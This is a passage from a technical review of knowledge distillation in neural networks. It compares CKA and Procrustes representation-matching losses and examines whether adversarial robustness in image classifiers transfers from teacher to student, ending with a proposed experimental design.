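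Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, argue that CKA is a poor target because its loss can be close to zero while the angles between representations are wrong. Their proof starts with a table K of dot products between vectors of length 1 and replaces it with

$$\tilde K=(1-\varepsilon)K+\varepsilon J$$

where J is a table of ones and ε is a number between 0 and 1, not a perturbation budget. At ε = ½, two vectors that pointed in opposite directions end up at right angles, yet centered CKA still gives a perfect score.

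This objection is weak. The new table is the old one with every vector shrunk equally and then shifted the same distance in one new direction. CKA is designed to be unaffected by either change, and the next layer's weights and biases can undo both. Procrustes distance is also unaffected after the usual centering and scaling.

A better reason to prefer Procrustes is that it gives more weight than CKA to low-variance directions. Suppose the teacher's layer varies in two directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and the student has matched only the first. The CKA loss is then 0.005, or 0.5% of its maximum, while the squared Procrustes distance is 0.093, or 4.7% of its maximum. Learning the second direction therefore reduces the Procrustes loss much more.

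Bhattarai and colleagues also compared the losses on 22,026 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all at right angles to one another. They used gradient descent to adjust a set of 500-dimensional student vectors, 256 at a time, and estimated how many were still nearly at right angles. Procrustes distance and a direct comparison of the dot-product tables preserved the most such vectors. With the CKA loss, the number dropped considerably even though CKA was close to 1. The small batches may have contributed to this result, because two unrelated sets of 256 random vectors, one in 1,000 dimensions and one in 500, already have a CKA of about 0.73.

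The advantage of Procrustes was smaller in real models. The researchers distilled a large BERT into a smaller one and tested the smaller model on judging grammar (CoLA), entailment (RTE) and paraphrase (MRPC).

| What the student learned from | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| The same, plus CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| The same, plus Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
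| CKA only | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes only | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

The gap between CKA and Procrustes on RTE is three answers out of 277. When the researchers distilled OPT, a 13-billion-parameter language model, into a version a tenth of its size, the scores from the two losses differed by at most 0.11 ROUGE-L points on three tests.

We can learn little about the representations from the last two rows, although Bhattarai and colleagues call matching hidden layers alone "disastrous". The students in those rows had untrained final classifiers, so they would have scored badly even with a perfect copy of the teacher's hidden layer.

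### Repairing four-bit models

A CKA loss can also preserve existing similarity. In *Beyond Output Matching*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) quantized language models to four bits per weight, then used distillation from the original models to recover the lost accuracy. The student starts as a rounded copy of its teacher, so their representations are nearly the same before training. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on tests of mathematics (AIME 2025), science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

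| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Last-layer CKA with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% | 1.00 |
| Quantized, no further training | 62.9% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 0.99 |
| Trained with KL | 68.5% | 59.5% | 57.9% | 0.86 |
| Trained with KL and CKA | 72.3% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 0.97 |

Training on KL alone made the model more accurate but its last layer less like the original's. Adding CKA restored most of the similarity, improved accuracy further, and increased training time by only 0.5%. Tu and colleagues conclude that recovering accuracy requires preserving internal geometry as well as matching outputs.

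The second row is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because the model with the highest CKA after quantization was also the least accurate. Last-layer CKA hardly reflected the damage from quantization. The CKA term may still be useful, perhaps because it gives every layer its own training signal, but the evidence for a benefit is limited. AIME has only 30 problems, and on a larger model, Nemotron 3 Nano, adding the CKA term raised the three scores by only 0.4, 0 and 1.4 points, even though last-layer CKA rose from 0.74 to 0.985.

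### Random projections

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *RAPID*, return to matching activations directly, but without training a projection. They argue that a learned projection can do part of the matching itself, and that this part is lost when the projection is discarded. RAPID instead reduces the teacher's activations to the student's width with a fixed random matrix of +1s and −1s, which roughly preserves the distances between them. For 40,000 points reduced to 640 dimensions, there is a 99% chance that every distance stays between 71.5% and 122% of its original value.

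The researchers then compared the students' representations of 500 maths problems with the teachers', using CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the similarities between pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other.

| Teacher and student | CKA: learned, random | RSA: learned, random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion to 270 million parameters | 0.379, 0.374 | 0.475, 0.506 |
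| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion to 0.5 billion | 0.896, 0.894 | 0.852, 0.845 |

If learned projections had done much of the matching themselves, random ones should have produced clearly higher similarity. They did so only for Gemma, and only when similarity was measured with RSA. The stronger reason to use random projections is that they gave similar results with 6–8% fewer parameters to train.

There is no student trained on outputs alone, so we can't tell from these scores whether either kind of projection made the student more like its teacher. The accuracy results don't help much either, because students scored about 25% on GPQA and in most runs on MMLU, another multiple-choice test, which is the score expected from guessing among four options.

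### Choosing which layers to match

*Latent-MOPD* uses CKA before training to examine which layers a student should match. The 1.5-billion-parameter student learns from three specialists, in maths, code and logic. With specialists from the same family, CKA averaged about 0.99 over the first 25 of 28 blocks and about 0.95 over the last three. With larger teachers developed separately, CKA fell to about 0.12 at block 13.

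The researchers matched the last three layers of teachers from the same family as the student, because there was still something to learn there. For the other teachers, they matched only the last layer, because the middle layers seemed too different. They therefore treated a relatively low CKA as a reason to match layers in the first case and not to match them in the second.

Training runs supported the first choice more than the second. Matching three layers beat matching one on eight of nine benchmarks for the same-family teachers, but the two options each did better on three of six benchmarks for the other teachers. The CKA pattern was also fragile, since setting the most active neurons to zero moved the lowest same-family scores from the last block to blocks 18, 19 and 22. *Latent-MOPD* concludes that CKA alone does not determine which layers are sufficient or best for transfer.

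### What a score means after training on it

When CKA is the training target, a high CKA shows that the optimization worked, but it is weak evidence that the student copied the teacher's representation, since quite different representations can reach the same score.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested this without a student network. They started with random synthetic data and used gradient descent to maximize its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they trained decoders to read task information, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or motion, from the synthetic data. On one dataset CKA came close to 1, but the decoder never performed as well on the synthetic data as on the real recordings.

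They also optimized pairs of scores together to see which combinations were possible. On the dataset they tested, a high Procrustes similarity guaranteed a high CKA, but CKA could be high even when Procrustes similarity was much lower. Distillation may rarely produce such extreme cases, because a student has less freedom than the table of numbers adjusted in the experiment. It must compute its activations from the input and usually has to match outputs too.

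Optimizing for a low similarity score can be just as misleading. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another. Their CKA fell, but their outputs and the gradients of the prediction loss at each layer remained very similar. This suggests that training rearranged the models' activations without changing much of what they computed.

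### Independent checks

A second similarity measure is useful only if the training target doesn't already imply it. Procrustes distance or nearest-neighbour overlap would be a useful check on a student trained on CKA, but a high CKA adds little if the student was trained on Procrustes distance. RAPID's CKA scores are more informative than those of the four-bit models because its students were trained on squared error. Whatever the training target, the comparison should use new inputs and include layers that were not part of the loss.

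Another option is to stop optimizing similarity and see whether it lasts. *Latent-MOPD* phases out its hidden-state loss after ten updates per teacher. By then, the mismatch with the same-family teachers had fallen to 30–39% of its first recorded value, and by the end of training it had fallen to 13–19%. The similarity therefore did not depend on continued use of the loss. The student was still learning from the teachers' outputs, though, so this doesn't show that the early matching caused the later fall.

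Probes can test for information carried by a direction with little variance, such as the bird attributes that students lost when trained on KL divergence. This requires training a probe on the student's own activations and comparing it with the same kind of probe trained on a student that learned only from the teacher's outputs.

The remaining check is to compare the student's predictions with the teacher's as well as with the right answers. *Latent-MOPD* did this at 335 points in maths, code and logic texts, using a student trained only on outputs as the control. Where the teachers disagreed, adding the hidden-state loss brought the student's predictions on maths closer to the maths teacher's, relative to the other two teachers'. For code and logic, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

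## Does robustness pass from teacher to student with the representation?

A student that copies a robust teacher's representation may not copy its robustness. The student and teacher can rely on different features and still have a CKA of 1 on clean photographs, like the ear and tail networks. An attack that changes only the features the student relies on fools the student but not the teacher.

Let t and s be the teacher's and student's representations, as vectors in the same space. An attack δ moves the student's representation by at most the distance it moves the teacher's, plus the mismatch between the two networks on the clean image and their mismatch on the attacked one:

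$$\lVert s(x+\delta)-s(x)\rVert\le\lVert t(x+\delta)-t(x)\rVert+\lVert s(x)-t(x)\rVert+\lVert s(x+\delta)-t(x+\delta)\rVert$$

A student that closely matches a robust teacher on both clean and perturbed images must be stable too. Distillation on clean images directly reduces only the mismatch on those images, so whether it also transfers robustness has to be tested.

### Robustness from images alone

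Ilyas and colleagues passed a robust network's features to a new network without giving it any of the robust network's activations or outputs. They inverted each CIFAR-10 training image through an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and kept the original label. They then trained the new network on these images without adversarial attacks. As a control, they did the same with images inverted through an ordinary network. The table gives accuracies on the original test images, with attack budgets measured in ℓ2 norm.

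| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, on images inverted through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, on images inverted through a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The control shows that inversion alone doesn't produce robustness, so the new network's robustness must come from what the robust network responds to. The new network is still far less robust than that network, partly because the inverted images differ from ordinary ones. In a separate test at ε = 0.25, robust accuracy was 62.5% on inverted test images and 48.3% on the originals.

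Another possible reason is that some attacks don't depend on features in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing fragile features from the training images would not prevent those examples.

### Matching a robust teacher's outputs

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, compared students that matched a teacher's outputs on clean images with students that matched them under attack. The second method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), minimizes

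$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,q(x+\delta)\big)$$

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and δ is a perturbation chosen to raise the student's loss on the correct label. The student thus learns to give an attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

All the students in the table are MobileNetV2s, which have about a fifth as many parameters as a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column gives results for a MobileNetV2 trained adversarially on labels, with no teacher.

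| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student, clean outputs | Student, ARD | No teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 50.2% | 46.9% |
| Robust Wide ResNet (TRADES), CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 21.7% | 50.4% | 46.9% |
| Robust Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 1.3% | 27.6% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% | 44.6% | 46.9% |

ARD gave the most robust students, but much of their robustness came from training on attacked images rather than from the teacher. A student whose teacher had no robustness still reached 44.6% robust accuracy. A robust teacher added only three to five percentage points over adversarial training alone.

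The students trained only on clean images are better evidence of transfer. They acquired most of the ResNet-18 teacher's robustness but much less of the Wide ResNet teachers'. One Wide ResNet had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, but its student reached only 5.5%. That student's clean accuracy was 92.5%, eight points above its teacher's.

One possible explanation is that the Wide ResNet had nearly fitted its training labels, so its outputs gave the student little information beyond the labels. A student that learns from labels alone can use fragile features, which would raise its clean accuracy and lower its robustness. Goldblum and colleagues also found that giving the label loss a weight of 5% reduced the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18's student from 38.2% to 9.7%.

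### The same comparison under stronger attacks

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that uses AutoAttack and includes feature matching. The teachers and students are all seven-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the feature-matching version, the student learns from the labels and is also trained to match its features for an attacked image to the teacher's features for the clean image.

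| What the student matches | Student's training images | ε = 2/255: clean, robust | ε = 8/255: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | clean | 89.9%, 30.7% | 81.3%, 0.5% |
| Outputs | attacked | 88.6%, 73.6% | 77.1%, 41.6% |
| Outputs | clean and attacked | 87.9%, 73.3% | 76.5%, 42.4% |
| Features | attacked | 89.5%, 73.6% | 79.0%, 37.5% |
| *Teacher, for comparison* | attacked | 88.7%, 72.4% | 79.0%, 42.5% |

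Melis and colleagues conclude that matching outputs on attacked images preserves the teacher's robustness most effectively. But the teacher has the same architecture as the students and also learned from attacked images, using their labels. Students trained on attacked images beat it by at most 1.2 points, so their robustness may come from that training, as the teacher's does. The table doesn't show that they inherited any robustness from the teacher.

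The students trained on clean images could only have got their robustness from the teacher, and they had almost none at the larger budget. It is unclear why Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18 teacher passed on so much more, but the architectures differ, and PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

Melis and colleagues mainly aim for certified robustness, which requires a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. With a loss term added for this purpose, output matching gave a certified accuracy of 65.2% at ε = 2/255 and feature matching gave 59.8%, although the feature-matching student resisted actual attacks slightly better (70.0% against 68.4%). The teacher's certified accuracy was close to zero, so the students can't have inherited certified robustness from it.

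### Matching hidden layers on clean images

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, came close to directly varying a network's similarity to a robust teacher. They took a Wide ResNet trained adversarially on CIFAR-100 and trained it further on clean CIFAR-10 images. A penalty with weight λ kept its last hidden layer close to the original network's.

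| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |

A stronger penalty preserved more robustness but lowered clean accuracy. However, the network started with the robust network's weights, so this shows that matching features can stop a network from losing robustness, but doesn't establish whether it can make a new network robust.

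Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, tested transfer to separate students, again without attacked images. They recorded the largest activation in each channel of a layer, which gives a vector a, and minimized

$$\left\lVert\frac{a_T}{\lVert a_T\rVert}-\frac{a_S}{\lVert a_S\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

at the end of each block, where T and S stand for teacher and student. This loss matches channels one by one, whereas CKA ignores their order. The full method also matches outputs and trains on mixup images, which are blends of two photographs.

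A Wide ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 90.8% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.9% at ε = 8/255. Published figures for the same architecture are 44.0% with standard adversarial training and 53.1% with TRADES. Awais and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested the students with 100-step PGD:

| What the student matched | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
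| Outputs only, no mixup | 89.4% | 0.2% |
| Channels only, no mixup | 92.9% | 48.4% |
| Full method | 90.8% | 56.7% |
| Full method, but only middle-block channels | 88.3% | 39.4% |
| Full method, but only last-block channels | 91.2% | 33.1% |

Matching the teacher's hidden channels on clean images was enough to transfer robustness, while matching its outputs on the same images transferred almost none. This is the strongest evidence that robustness can pass through hidden layers. The reason may be that matching hundreds of channels at several depths leaves the student less room to substitute fragile features than matching ten outputs does.

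The method failed for very small students. A Wide ResNet with 0.2% of the teacher's parameters reached only 1.2% robust accuracy, compared with 38.9% after ordinary adversarial training. The small network could therefore learn some robustness, but not by imitating this teacher.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) combines several of these approaches. It uses an ordinary teacher for clean images and a robust teacher for attacked ones. The student matches the robust teacher's hidden features as well as its outputs.

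### More robust teachers can produce less robust students

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace some failures of distillation to features the student can't represent. They trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. All 60 failed on the same 5,217 training images. For a much larger Wide ResNet, the number was 1,559, which suggests that large networks can use robust features that smaller ones can't.

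A confident teacher can do harm on these images. The student can't copy the feature behind the teacher's answer, so it lowers its loss by memorising noise in the individual images, which an attacker can exploit. With an uncertain teacher, the student doesn't memorise this noise because doing so wouldn't lower its loss. Lee and Chung prove that both outcomes occur in a two-layer network, under the strong assumption that the student cannot detect one robust feature at all.

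They also compared two real teachers using five distillation methods, including ARD. One teacher was very confident on the difficult images, with an average entropy of 0.06, and the other was uncertain, with an entropy of 1.88 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30). The choice of teacher affected the students' robustness more than the choice of method. The students' AutoAttack accuracy averaged 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one.

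These teachers differ in other ways, but entropy also correlated strongly with student robustness across a large set of public models. The teacher's robust accuracy correlated negatively with student robustness. Lee and Chung did not measure how similar the students' representations were to the teachers'. If their explanation is right, similarity should be lowest on the images the student can't learn.

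Training can also account for how the teacher behaves under attack. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) trains the student on two sets of altered images, one made to attack the student and one made to limit the teacher's loss. Its students had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of the student methods compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

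### Students can inherit weaknesses

Distillation can also pass on a teacher's vulnerabilities. Ojha and colleagues attacked ordinary ImageNet teachers using 5,000 test images, kept the roughly 85% of attacks that succeeded, and tried those images on the students. With a ResNet-50 teacher, the attacks fooled a ResNet-18 student trained on labels 44.2% of the time and a distilled one 48–52% of the time, depending on the distillation method.

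Two other pairs of convolutional networks showed the same trend. For one pair, Ojha and colleagues also tested the students on images that fooled an unrelated network. These images fooled distilled students and students trained on labels about equally often, so distillation had not made the students easier to fool in general.

The effect is small. Every one of these images would fool a student that shared all of its teacher's weaknesses, and distillation closed only 7–14% of the gap to that level. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet-18, distillation did not increase how often the images fooled the student. This fits the paper's CKA results, although those came from clean images and a different transformer.

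### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports both the student's robust accuracy and the similarity between teacher and student representations on attacked images. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) comes closest. It distils many robust teachers into ResNet-18s using six methods and lists, for each teacher, the students' AutoAttack accuracy and the share of adversarial examples that transfer between the networks. But transfer measures shared behaviour, which need not go together with a high CKA.

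A direct test could work as follows:

1. Train one robust teacher and six kinds of student with the same architecture. The students learn from labels, the teacher's outputs or the teacher's hidden features, in each case on either clean or attacked images. Repeat this with several random seeds.
2. Repeat the distillation with an ordinary teacher, to separate the effect of the teacher's robustness from the effect of distillation.
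3. Compare each student with the robust teacher, layer by layer, using debiased CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap. Do this on clean images, on one shared set of attacked images and on attacks made against each student.
4. Measure every student's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

The students trained on attacked images and labels, without a teacher, would show how much similarity adversarial training produces on its own. Among students trained only on clean images, those whose representations of attacked images are closer to the teacher's should be more robust if robustness passes to the student with the representation. Similarity in the early and middle layers matters most, since some similarity near the output is expected anyway.

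A correlation would still not show that the similarity causes the robustness. Researchers could test this by training more students with the same objective plus a penalty on similarity to the teacher under attack. If similarity fell on all three measures but robust accuracy did not, the students could be robust without sharing the teacher's representation.
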